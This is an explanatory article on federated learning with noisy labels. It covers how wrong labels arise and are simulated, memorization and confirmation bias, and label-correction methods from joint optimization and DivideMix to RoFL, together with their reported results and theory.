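# Correcting wrong labels with a global model's predictions in federated learning

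## Federated training, wrong labels and pseudo-labels

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many clients, such as hospitals, phones or companies, without the data leaving them. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own examples, and a central server combines the copies into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for data on phones, which is often private, large or both.

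A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as a photograph of a truck with the label "truck". Some labels are usually wrong, and in federated learning nobody can pool the data to find and fix them. A common remedy is to have the global model, or another model trained for the purpose, predict a class for each doubtful example. The client then trains on that prediction instead of the label. But the model has usually learned from the same wrong labels. It may repeat those errors or add its own, and later training then uses the wrong predictions.

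### One round of training

The standard procedure, federated averaging or FedAvg, runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends each one the current global model, which is a long list of numbers, the parameters $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ compares the model's predictions with the labels of its own $n_k$ examples, adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference, and typically goes through its data several times in this way. That yields a local model with parameters $w^k_{t+1}$. The client sends back this model and no data, and the server takes a weighted average:

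$$w_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k\, w^k_{t+1}}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k} .$$

If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their models get weights of 10%, 30% and 60%. The weights depend only on the number of examples, so a client with half its labels wrong counts as much as an equally large client with no wrong labels.

Averaging the parameters of unrelated models doesn't work. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit classifiers that had started from different random parameters, the resulting model performed poorly. But when two classifiers started from the same parameters and trained on separate sets of 600 images, their average fitted the full training set better than either of them did. FedAvg relies on this by starting all clients in a round from the same global model.

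An engineer with all the data in one place can inspect it directly. In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019) list uses for such inspection, including studying misclassified examples and labelling by hand. They point out that federated learning rules it out, because the engineer sees only aggregates such as accuracy figures and model parameters. They instead trained a generative model, under privacy guarantees, whose synthetic examples reveal bugs in the data. These can expose a fault that affects many examples, but a hospital cannot use them to identify which of its scans has the wrong diagnosis.

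The hospital could recheck its own scans, but this would take more expert time. The server cannot correct them, an example that Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give in their review of the field, *Federated learning with noisy labels*. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *FedCorr* that the many repair methods designed for pooled data perform badly when noise differs between clients, because each client's data set is typically small and privacy rules out combining the data sets.

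### Where wrong labels come from, and how experiments imitate them

Many labels in the first applications took no extra work to collect. On a phone keyboard, for example, the next word the user types is the label. In other applications, someone has to supply the labels. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of eighteen training methods, traces errors to automatic labelling (for example, from keywords on a web page or an imperfect older model), annotators without the necessary expertise, and participants who make little effort or mislabel on purpose. For hospitals, *Revisiting Early-Learning Regularization* (Kim, Kim and Yun, 2024) adds difficult terminology and data-entry mistakes. *A Second Opinion for Every Label* (Peng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors also differ between clients, since one may keep confusing a particular pair of classes while another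 errs across many.

Researchers need to know the correct labels to test whether a method repairs wrong ones, so they usually take a clean data set and deliberately corrupt some of its labels. They describe the corruption with a transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ receives label $j$. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes the two usual forms. With $K$ classes and a noise rate $\varepsilon$, both have $T_{ii} = 1-\varepsilon$. Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly, so $T_{ij} = \varepsilon/(K-1)$ for every wrong class $j$. Asymmetric noise, in its common form of a pair flip, assigns all of $\varepsilon$ to a single wrong class to imitate people confusing two similar classes.

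With ten classes and 40% noise, a symmetric flip gives each wrong class about 4.4% of a class's examples, and a pair flip gives one wrong class the whole 40%. Under symmetric noise the right label remains the most common one for its class until the noise rate reaches 90%. Under pair flips it loses that position at 50%. (Recipes vary in a way that affects the numbers. Kim and colleagues draw the replacement from all classes, the true one included, so with ten classes a nominal 40% leaves only about 36% of labels wrong.)

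Federated experiments also vary the noise rate from client to client. Jiang and colleagues raise it steadily from zero at the first client to 40% or 80% at the last. Kim and colleagues use a method from Xu and colleagues in which a fraction $\rho$ of clients is noisy, and each noisy client has a random noise rate between a minimum $\tau$ and 100%. With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\tau = 0$, the average rate over all clients is 40%, but some clients are clean and others have rates near 100%.

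Clients can also differ in which wrong labels they assign. *FedRG* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noise that follows the same matrix at every client from noise confined to the classes a client holds, so that a client without trucks never mislabels an image as "truck". Peng and colleagues give each client its own set of wrong classes to flip labels to. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, 9 of 20 clients flip each class to only one wrong class. Pooled over all clients, though, the most frequent wrong label for a class accounts for just 33% of that class's errors on average, so a single matrix for the whole federation would miss most of the pattern in the errors.

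Clients' data sets also differ in distribution, which makes the data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Experimenters produce such data in two main ways. They can sort the images by class, cut them into shards and give each client a few; with 100 clients and five shards each, no client has more than five of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They can also draw each client's share from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\beta$, where a smaller $\beta$ makes the split more uneven.

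The unevenness lowers performance considerably. With symmetric noise rising to 40%, Jiang and colleagues measured F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for plain FedAvg of 73.4 at $\beta = 1$, 62.7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 60.1 with shards. With noise rising to 80%, each score was another 18 to 21 points lower.

### The data sets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers mostly add artificial errors to the labels. Wei and colleagues instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the training images, and published the results as CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N (together CIFAR-N). *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2015) introduced Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures from shopping sites, each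 labelled using keywords in the seller's text.

| Data set | Classes | Where the labels come from | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 10, 100 | Original labels plus artificial flips | Set by the experimenter |
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 10 | Majority vote of three workers | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10N, random | 10 | One of the three workers | 17.23% to 18.12% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 10 | A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.21% |
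| CIFAR-100N | 100 | One worker | 40.20% |
| Clothing1M | 14 | Keywords in sellers' text | 38.46% |

The Clothing1M figure comes from a hand-checked portion in which 61.54% of labels were right, so 38.46% were wrong. Jiang and colleagues give 39.46%, which does not match the original. The "worst" version of CIFAR-10N is a stress test and overstates how often a typical worker errs. In CIFAR-10N, all three workers were right on 59.79% of the images but agreed on 60.27%, so on roughly one image in 200 they agreed on the same wrong label, which a vote among them could not correct.

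Human errors are also less evenly spread than artificial ones. In CIFAR-10N, annotators mislabeled trucks as automobiles, and automobiles as trucks, roughly 25 to 30% of the time, far more often than they confused other pairs. Their errors also depended on the individual picture as well as its class. Ordinary training on the "worst" labels reached an accuracy 9 points lower than training on artificial flips with the same transition matrix. On CIFAR-100 the difference was only 1.2 points. Artificial noise can clearly make a method look more accurate on CIFAR-10 than it would be with human errors, but it is hard to say how large this effect is in general.

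Clothing1M is similar. Sellers label hoodies as windbreakers or jackets, and different sellers have different biases. Jiang and colleagues assign its images at random to 100 clients and describe the result as non-IID. But random assignment should give every client much the same mixture of sellers and mistakes, so the experiment tests realistic errors but hardly tests differences in errors between clients.

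### Memorization and confirmation bias

A neural network can memorize wrong labels, which here means learning to predict them for the mislabelled training examples. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, flipped 40% of CIFAR-10's labels at random and followed the network's predictions during training. Early on, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it predicted the wrong labels. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) had already reported that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize afterwards.

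This order follows from the usual training loss, cross-entropy. Each example influences the model in proportion to $p - y$, where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. At first $p$ is far from $y$ for nearly every example, so the correctly labelled majority determines how the model changes. Once the model fits that majority, the influence of those examples fades towards zero, while the influence of the mislabelled examples has grown, so the model starts to fit the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a linear classifier.

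Many remedies therefore begin with a warm-up, some ordinary training rounds before any label changes, and try to use the model before its accuracy starts to fall. Federated training may not have such an early period of rising accuracy. Jiang and colleagues saw test accuracy rise and then fall when all clients had the same noise rate and IID data, but they did not find this early period when the rates differed between clients.

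A pseudo-label is a model's prediction used as a training label. If the model gives an image a probability of 0.7 for truck, 0.25 for automobile and 0.05 for everything else, the hard pseudo-label is "truck" and the soft pseudo-label is the whole list of probabilities. Relabelling means replacing the given label with either. Dong and colleagues divide the federated methods into those that relabel only the examples they first identify as doubtful and those that revise every label. FedNoiL, one of the methods they review, is among the simplest of the first kind. It uses the global model's confidence to identify a client's doubtful labels and the same model's predictions to replace them. Many designs add a confidence threshold, a predicted probability that a pseudo-label must reach before the client uses it.

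Thresholds help only if confident predictions tend to be correct, and training on pseudo-labels can make that untrue. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define confirmation bias as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. The network predicts a wrong class, trains on it, becomes more confident in it and becomes harder to correct. They measured the damage on unlabeled images. Kim and colleagues treat memorization as a form of confirmation bias. The distinction is still useful because a memorized error starts with the annotator, while an error from confirmation bias starts with the model. An annotator's error can also become the model's, as the next example shows.

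### One mislabelled image

For example, a client might label a photograph of a truck "automobile", while the global model it receives gives the image a probability of 0.7 for truck and 0.2 for automobile (the numbers are invented). Local training treats the label as correct, so $p - y$ is $-0.8$ for automobile and $+0.7$ for truck. Each training step on this image therefore raises the probability of automobile and lowers that of truck. After a few passes over a small data set, the local model may well give automobile 0.95.

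The client now sends its parameters to the server. If ten equally large clients take part in the round, its parameters have a weight of one tenth in the average. This is only a rough guide to the client's influence, because averaging parameters is not the same as averaging predictions. If the other nine clients label trucks correctly, their updates counteract this client's, and the global model probably still predicts "truck". If they also confuse trucks with automobiles, as many people do, the updates reinforce each other.

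In the next round, the client checks the label against the new global model's prediction. Suppose the model now gives automobile a probability of 0.8. The label looks correct by every usual signal, because the prediction agrees with it, the confidence is high, and the loss, $-\ln 0.8$, is only 0.22. The client keeps the label, trains on it again and sends another update in the same direction. If the model had given truck 0.8 instead, the client would have corrected the label, and its next update would have helped every client. The case for trusting the global model depends on this second outcome being more common. Both Kim and colleagues and *Learning Locally, Revising Globally* (2024) found that the global model memorizes fewer wrong labels than the clients' local models do.

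### Three ways to fail

The model may predict the same wrong label the example already has, as it did with the truck. The label then does not change, so counting changed labels does not reveal the error.

Correction with the global model's predictions may replace a client's right label with a wrong one, which is worse than doing nothing. Rare classes are especially at risk. Wen and colleagues point out that a model trained on unbalanced data has a high loss on examples of rare classes whether or not their labels are correct, so a method that treats high loss as a sign of error will flag correct labels as wrong.

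The method may also replace one wrong label with another, for example by changing a truck's label from "automobile" to "ship". This would count as a success in a score for detecting wrong labels, even though the client would still have a wrong label.

When experimenters add artificial noise to CIFAR, they know every true label and can count all three. Nobody knows the true label for most of Clothing1M's training images, and test accuracy combines the three into one number.

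How much each failure costs depends on the client's noise rate. Suppose a client replaces every label with the model's hard prediction. Let $a$ be the share of its correctly labelled examples that the model gets wrong, and $c$ the share of its mislabelled examples for which the model finds the true class. Relabelling then lowers the number of wrong labels only if

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a < \varepsilon\, c .$$

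Suppose $a = 10\%$ and a client has 1,000 images. If 400 labels are wrong, the model spoils 60 of the 600 correct ones, so it must fix more than 60 of the 400 wrong ones to reduce the number of errors. If 100 labels are wrong, it spoils 90 of the 900 correct ones and must fix more than 90 of the 100 wrong ones. Clients of both kinds may belong to the same federation and receive the same global model.

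## When a model learns from its own corrections

Relabelling once succeeds if the model corrects more labels than it makes wrong. Most methods relabel repeatedly, however, so from the second pass on, the model has already trained on its own earlier predictions. Researchers first studied the effects on pooled data, where one network trains on every example. This setting is easier than federated learning, so a method that fails in it is unlikely to do better when the data are split among clients.

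### Replacing every label

Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, repeatedly replace all the labels without trying to tell wrong ones from right ones. In each epoch (one pass through the data), the network trains on the current labels, and then its predictions become the new labels. On CIFAR-10, the replacement starts after a warm-up of about 70 epochs. Each new label is a soft pseudo-label, the average of the network's predictions over the last ten epochs. After 200 epochs, a fresh network trains on the final labels in the ordinary way.

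Two shortcuts would let the network reach a low loss without learning anything useful. It could predict "truck" for every image, in which case every label would become "truck" and match the prediction perfectly. Or it could stop changing: as soon as each soft label equals the current prediction, $p - y$ is zero and training has nothing left to correct. Tanaka and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the usual loss $L_c$, which measures how far the predictions are from the current labels:

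$$L = L_c + \alpha \sum_{j} \pi_j \ln\frac{\pi_j}{\bar p_j} - \frac{\beta}{n} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_{ij} \ln p_{ij} .$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability the network assigns to class $j$ for image $i$, $\bar p_j$ is its average over the images, and $\pi_j$ is the share of images that should belong to class $j$. The $\alpha$ term grows when the network predicts some classes too often and others too rarely. The $\beta$ term is the entropy of the predictions, which is highest for evenly spread probabilities and zero for complete certainty, so minimizing it pushes each prediction towards a single class.

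Both penalties have drawbacks. The $\alpha$ term requires knowing each class's share of the data, which is 10% in CIFAR-10, and Tanaka and colleagues note that their version cannot handle very many classes or extreme imbalance. A federated client with only five of the ten classes would be extremely imbalanced, and assuming equal shares would push its model to predict classes it doesn't have. The $\beta$ term makes the network more certain of its predictions, whether or not they are right.

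The method worked well on random noise. Tanaka and colleagues gave 70% of the CIFAR-10 images a random label, which left about 63% of the labels wrong. Ordinary training ended at 36.6% test accuracy and the new method at 86.0%. But ordinary training had reached 78.4% at its best epoch, so most of the difference came from avoiding late memorization of the wrong labels. On Clothing1M, the method raised accuracy from 69.2% to 72.2%.

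In the same 70% experiment, starting relabelling at epoch 50 instead of immediately raised validation accuracy from 38.0% to 84.7%. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also mattered. With a high rate, the network kept its accuracy when trained on noisy labels, but with a rate ten times lower, it gradually memorized them.

Tanaka and colleagues also checked how often the final labels were right at each level of confidence. Their asymmetric noise adds errors to only five of the ten classes, so a rate of 40% makes about 20% of all labels wrong.

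| Highest probability in the soft label | Correct, 70% symmetric noise | Correct, 40% asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 70.6% | 91.3% |
| Below 0.90 | 53.3% | 73.1% |

This is good evidence for confidence thresholds, though the same threshold can result in very different error rates under different noise. Even with confidence above 0.99, roughly 690 of 27,591 labels were wrong in the symmetric experiment.

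The method failed on errors that came from another network. Tanaka and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 images through a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. They grouped the images by the features it computed and used the groups as labels. Only 62.5% of these labels were correct, a higher error rate than in the experiment with 30% random labels. Yet a new network fitted them with a lower loss, and the method hardly corrected them.

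The likely reason is that these errors followed visual patterns that a similar network learns easily, while joint optimization changes labels that are hard to fit. The same problem could arise in any scheme that trains one model on another's predictions, including relabelling by a global model, and the second model's training may show no sign of the errors.

### Measuring confirmation bias

Arazo and colleagues applied the same procedure, with both penalties, to data in which wrong labels could come only from the network. They kept the correct labels of a few CIFAR-10 images and removed the labels from the rest. The network trained on the labeled images for ten epochs, then gave the remaining images soft pseudo-labels and updated those labels after every epoch. The table gives the share of validation images that the network misclassified.

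| Training | 500 correct labels | 4,000 correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 correctly labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With 500 labels, plain pseudo-labelling was probably worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. A network trained on only the 500 labelled images, with somewhat stronger safeguards against overfitting, had a test error of 43.64%. Arazo and colleagues also found that under plain pseudo-labelling, the network's confidence in its wrong predictions rose sharply during training, as one would expect from confirmation bias.

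Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and of their labels. For images $x_p$ and $x_q$ with labels $y_p$ and $y_q$, the network receives

$$x = \delta x_p + (1-\delta)x_q, \qquad y = \delta y_p + (1-\delta) y_q,$$

with a random $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A blend of 70% truck and 30% frog has the label 0.7 truck and 0.3 frog. Because training rarely demands complete certainty, the network becomes less overconfident, and its wrong pseudo-labels become less extreme. They are still wrong, however. Mixup lowers the error by more than a third with 4,000 correct labels but leaves it at 32.10% with 500.

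With 500 labels, the remaining problem is that pseudo-labels far outnumber correct labels. The network trains on batches of 100 images, and a random batch contains about one correctly labelled image, so the ratio is almost 90 to 1. Requiring at least 16 correctly labelled images per batch reduces it to about 5 to 1. Requiring at least 64 was worse, with an error of 19.40%, perhaps because the network then saw the same 500 images too often.

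A setting that controls confirmation bias in one network can evidently fail in another. With 500 labels, mixup and the minimum of 16, a different architecture (a Wide ResNet) had an error of 29.50%. Adding random colour changes and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the error to 10.94%, but a higher dropout rate without the colour changes gave 30.56%.

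A client with noisy labels can use mixup, but it cannot guarantee 16 correct labels per batch because its correct labels are not marked. It first has to select which labels to treat as correct.

### DivideMix

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, make that decision afresh in every epoch. They train two networks, A and B, on the same data:

1. Both networks go through a warm-up on all the labels, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 30 on CIFAR-100.
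2. Network A computes its loss on every image. A Gaussian mixture model, here a pair of overlapping bell curves, then describes how the losses are distributed. The curve with the lower average loss stands for correct labels, and $w_i$ is the probability that image $i$ belongs to it.
3. Network B keeps the labels of images with $w_i$ of at least 0.5 and drops the rest. In the same way, B's losses decide which labels A keeps.
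4. For an image with a kept label $y_i$, the training target is $w_i y_i + (1-w_i)p_i$, where $p_i$ is the prediction of the network in training. For an image without a label, the target is the average of both networks' predictions.
5. The method sharpens the targets, blends the images with mixup and trains the network on them.

Sharpening squares the model's predicted probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Probabilities of 0.7 for truck and 0.25 for automobile become about 0.89 and 0.11. Sharpening helps if the prediction is right but strengthens the error if it is wrong.

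Exchanging the split is meant to stop a network from confirming its own mistakes. If A has memorized the label "automobile" for a truck, its loss on that image is low, so its own split would keep the label. B may not have memorized this label, because it started from different random parameters and saw the images in a different order. But both networks learned from the same annotators' labels, so if many trucks are labeled "automobile", both may learn the same confusion, and the exchange won't reveal it.

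Such class-specific errors already cause problems during the warm-up. After ten epochs with 40% asymmetric noise, the network's predictions were so confident that most losses were close to zero, and the bell curves could not separate right from wrong labels. Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty for confident predictions during the warm-up, the exact opposite of Tanaka and colleagues' $\beta$ term.

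DivideMix was more accurate than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with 90% symmetric noise, it reached 76.0%, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training at its best epoch. With 40% asymmetric noise, the figures were 93.4% and 85.0%, and on Clothing1M they were 74.8% and 69.2%.

The second network contributed less to this than the design suggests. Li and colleagues also trained a single network that split the data by its own losses. One network from the pair, tested alone, was only 0.2 to 2.2 points more accurate than this single network, with the largest gains at high noise rates. Mixing predictions into the kept labels mattered more under asymmetric noise, where leaving it out lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 87.7%, presumably because many wrong labels have a low loss there and are kept.

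### Wrong corrections at high noise rates

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, trained DivideMix on CIFAR-10 with 90% symmetric noise and, at each epoch, compared its predictions for the training images with the given and true labels. Few predictions repeated a wrong given label, so the method had largely prevented memorization. But throughout training, a large share of predictions matched neither the given label nor the true one. The network was now learning from its own mistakes instead of the annotator's.

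Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to step 3. Once DivideMix drops a label, the pseudo-label has no competition. Their alternative, Robust LR (short for robust label refurbishment), keeps some of the given label $y$ for every image:

$$y^* = w\,y + (1-w)\,\hat y .$$

The weight $w$ comes from the other network's losses, as in DivideMix, and $\hat y$ is the sharpened average of both networks' predictions. If an image labeled "automobile" has a weight of 0.3 and a prediction of 0.8 truck and 0.2 ship, DivideMix would discard the label and train on the prediction. Robust LR would instead train on a target of 0.56 truck, 0.30 automobile and 0.14 ship. The given label has some influence even when it is wrong, but a wrong prediction no longer determines the whole target.

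Robust LR also calculates losses and pseudo-labels from lightly altered images, with small shifts and mirror flips, but trains its networks on heavily altered ones, with distorted shapes, changed colours and blanked-out squares.

With 90% symmetric noise, Robust LR reached 92.8%, almost 17 points more than DivideMix. Much of that improvement probably came from the heavy alterations. AugDesc, an earlier method that used the same kind, had already reached 89.6%. Chen and colleagues tested the contribution of each part by removing it:

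| Version, CIFAR-10 with 90% symmetric noise | Best epoch | Last ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Full Robust LR | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Fixed weight $w = 0.5$ | 87.6% | 31.1% |
| One network | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| Either the label or the pseudo-label, no mixing | 73.8% | 23.9% |
| Light alterations only | 48.7% | 24.3% |

Without the heavy alterations, Robust LR did much worse than DivideMix, so mixing the two labels is not enough on its own. The right-hand column matters more for federated learning, because a federation may have no correctly labelled validation images to show which epoch is best and when to stop. Three of the four reduced versions had collapsed by the end of training, though Chen and colleagues say that further tuning can stabilize training without the mixing. At 20% noise these choices mattered much less, and every version had a best accuracy between 92.6% and 96.5%.

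The loss-based split estimated the amount of noise well, but it did not supply the correct labels. It marked 18%, 44%, 70% and 78% of labels as probably wrong when the true shares were 18%, 45%, 72% and 81%.

### What theory proves about retraining

It may seem odd that training on a model's own predictions can help at all, since the predictions contain no information beyond the data and the original labels. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, prove that it can for a very simple classifier. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, $x_i$, and its true label is $+1$ or $-1$. A flat boundary separates the two classes with a gap on either side. Each label flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$, which is below one half, and gives a noisy label $\hat y_i$. The classifier learns twice:

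$$\hat\theta_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat y_i x_i, \qquad \tilde y_i = \operatorname{sign}(x_i \cdot \hat\theta_0), \qquad \hat\theta_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \tilde y_i x_i .$$

The method first averages the examples, each multiplied by its noisy label, to get $\hat\theta_0$. It then uses $\hat\theta_0$ to predict a hard label $\tilde y_i$ for every example and averages again with the predicted labels to get $\hat\theta_1$. Das and colleagues prove that $\hat\theta_1$ is more accurate than $\hat\theta_0$ on new examples if $\varepsilon$ is close enough to one half and $n$ lies between $d/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ and $d^2/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. They suspect that the upper limit on $n$ is only an artifact of their proof.

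The improvement comes from averaging. Random flips partly cancel out, so $\hat\theta_0$ points in roughly the right direction, and a mislabelled example far from the boundary still falls on its true side. The predicted labels used in the second average therefore contain fewer errors than the noisy ones.

Whether a model improves by retraining on its own corrected labels depends on how far apart the classes are. In a simulation with 300 examples and 40% label noise, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the classes were far apart. When they were closer together, accuracy stayed at 68%.

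Small clients may not have enough examples to meet the lower limit on $n$. The factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ is about 2.8 at 20% noise and 25 at 40%, so a client needs roughly nine times as many examples at the higher rate. If it has too few, its first model may be less accurate than the labels it would replace.

A model's uncertainty can be useful, but hard labels discard it. In *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, Das and Sanghavi (2023) analyse a "teacher" that learns from noisy labels and a "student" of the same design that learns from the teacher's soft predictions. They assume unlimited data and two equally large classes whose labels are flipped at random. They also assume that the two classes' features don't overlap and that any two training examples of the same class are equally similar.

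In a middle range of noise rates, the teacher misclassifies every mislabelled training example and the student classifies all of them correctly. For one setting of the teacher's regularization, the theorem guarantees this at noise rates between 37.5% and 46.1%. Below the middle range the teacher makes no mistakes, and above it the student fails too.

*Rethinking Self-Distillation* extends the idea to $K$ classes and many repetitions. In the simplified model of *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024), the prediction of the $t$-th model in the chain for a training image is

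$$u^t\, y + (v^t - u^t)\,\bar y + \frac{1-v^t}{K}\mathbf{1},$$

where $y$ is the image's given label, $\bar y$ is the average given label of all images with the same true class, and $u$ and $v$ are constants with $0<u<v<1$. The last term adds the same amount to every class. Since $u^t$ shrinks faster than $v^t$, the image's own label counts for less and less compared with the average for its class.

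Suppose that 40% of trucks have a wrong label and that $v = 2u$ (again, invented numbers). For a truck with the label "automobile", the second model predicts "truck" if the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes. If all the errors are "automobile", the third model is the first to predict "truck". But if 60% of trucks have the label "automobile", that label has the largest share of the average, and the third model predicts "automobile" even for the trucks whose labels were correct.

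Das and Sanghavi's experiments support the claim about noise rates. They trained only the last layer of a network on fixed, pre-trained features. When half the labels were randomly wrong, the student was 8.5 points more accurate than the teacher on Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, and 2.1 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. With no added noise, the student was 0.04 to 0.37 points less accurate than the teacher on all three data sets they tested. The same rule can therefore help clients with noisy labels but slightly harm those with clean labels.

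A cautious alternative is to retrain only on examples whose given label matches the prediction. Das and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 after adding heavy random noise to the labels for privacy, which left only 32.6% of them correct. The first model's predictions were right for 59.3% of the training images. Predictions and labels agreed on 31% of the images, and 76.2% of those labels were correct. Retraining on all predictions raised test accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%, while retraining on only the agreed labels raised it to 63.8%.

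This approach discards labels instead of correcting them. It works best when the model's wrong predictions rarely match the wrong labels, as with random errors. When the annotators and the model both confuse trucks with automobiles, they will often agree on the wrong class. Das and colleagues still report a benefit with human annotation errors, so this problem does not necessarily cancel the gain.

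### Networks that can memorize

The classifier in Das and colleagues' proof is an average over all the examples, and it cannot memorize individual labels when there are many more examples than parameters. A deep network can memorize them, as Tanaka and colleagues' network did when it eventually fitted its training labels almost perfectly even at a nominal noise rate of 90%. Such a network predicts the labels it was given, so retraining on its predictions changes nothing.

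Relabelling therefore has to start before the network has memorized much. In their main CIFAR experiments, Das and colleagues used 5,000 correctly labelled images to decide when to stop training, though they also found gains without them. Retraining did not make up for the greater memorization of a larger network. On CIFAR-100 with moderate noise, retraining on agreed labels raised a small network's accuracy from 44.5% to 51.3%. A network with nearly six times as many parameters went from 37.5% to 43.9%, still below the small network's accuracy before retraining.

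Better knowledge of the noise does not solve this either. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, gave a training method called forward correction the exact transition matrix $T$, which researchers normally have to estimate. The method uses $T$ to convert the network's predicted probabilities for the true classes into probabilities for the noisy labels, then compares those with the labels in the data, which it leaves unchanged. With unlimited data, it would find the best possible classifier. In practice, test accuracy rose early, then fell, and ended no higher than with uncorrected training.

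The loss on a single image shows why. If the given label is $j$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sum_k T_{kj}\, p_k ,$$

which is smallest when the network puts all its probability on the class $k$ with the largest $T_{kj}$. For the label "automobile" under 40% symmetric noise, $T_{kj}$ is 0.6 for automobiles and about 0.044 for every other class. The network can therefore minimize the loss by predicting "automobile" with certainty, exactly as it would without any correction. Many noisy labels for the same image would prevent this, but each training image has only one. A client that knew its own noise pattern perfectly would still have to prevent memorization, for instance by stopping early or, as in the federated method FedSO, by judging each label with a model that never trained on it.

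### What changes with separate clients

Non-IID data violate further assumptions in the proofs. Das and Sanghavi assume classes of equal size, but a client may have hundreds of images of trucks and none of ships. Both analyses also assume that labels are flipped at random at a single rate and that a single model is trained on one data set, and neither assumption fits a typical federation.

Still, the role of the average label $\bar y$ gives a reason to prefer a global model to a local one. If one client labels 60% of its trucks "automobile" but the other clients make different mistakes, "truck" remains the most common label for trucks across the federation, and a model that learned from all the clients could correct that client's labels. But if most clients make the same mistake, repeated relabelling would spread it to the rest.

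## RoFL: the global model labels the examples a client doubts

Yang, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Learning with Noisy Labels*, presented what they believed was the first federated method for noisy labels, which later papers call RoFL or RFL. It builds on joint optimization, the method of Tanaka and colleagues in which a network replaces labels with its own predictions. Yang and colleagues argued that if a client's local model supplies the pseudo-labels during local training, it becomes "self-biased", the confirmation bias that Arazo and colleagues had measured. The clients' models then drift apart, which makes their average worse. RoFL therefore takes the pseudo-labels from the global model.

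### The algorithm

RoFL uses the local model to choose which labels to replace and the global model to supply the new ones. It chooses by comparing features, the numbers that a network computes from an image just before its final layer turns them into class probabilities. A class's centroid is the average of the features of images with that label. Clients send their centroids to the server along with their models, and the server combines the centroids into global ones, giving more weight to those that resemble the previous global centroids. The centroids add only 0.01% to 0.03% to the data sent.

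In each round, a client works as follows:

1. It receives the global model and the global centroids. It runs the global model once over all its images and stores the predictions as soft pseudo-labels $\hat y_i$.
2. It trains a local copy in small batches. For each image $x_i$ in a batch, it finds the class whose centroid has the highest cosine similarity to the image's features $F(x_i)$. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.)
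3. If that class matches the given label $y_i$, the example counts as confident and the mask $m_i$ is 1. Otherwise $m_i$ is 0.
4. It adjusts the local model to reduce the loss below.
5. It updates its centroids from the images in the batch with the smallest losses, whose labels are more likely to be right.

$$L = \sum_i \big[m_i\,\ell(p_i, y_i) + (1-m_i)\,\ell(p_i,\hat y_i)\big] + \lambda_{cen}\sum_i m_i\,\lVert F(x_i) - f^{\,y_i}\rVert^2 - \lambda_e \sum_i\sum_j p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}$$

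Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $p_i$ is the local model's prediction and $f^{\,y_i}$ is the client's centroid for the given label. The model trains on the given label for confident examples and on the global pseudo-label for the rest. The $\lambda_{cen}$ term pulls the features of confident images towards their label's centroid, so that different clients' models represent the same class, such as trucks, in similar ways. The last term is the entropy penalty from joint optimization. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda_{cen}$ to 1 and $\lambda_e$ to 0.8.

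Training on CIFAR-10 ran for 1,000 rounds. The first 100 rounds used the given label for every image, because introducing pseudo-labels earlier lowered accuracy. RoFL never overwrites a given label. The client recomputes the mask for every batch and the pseudo-labels every round, so a later model can undo a wrong correction.

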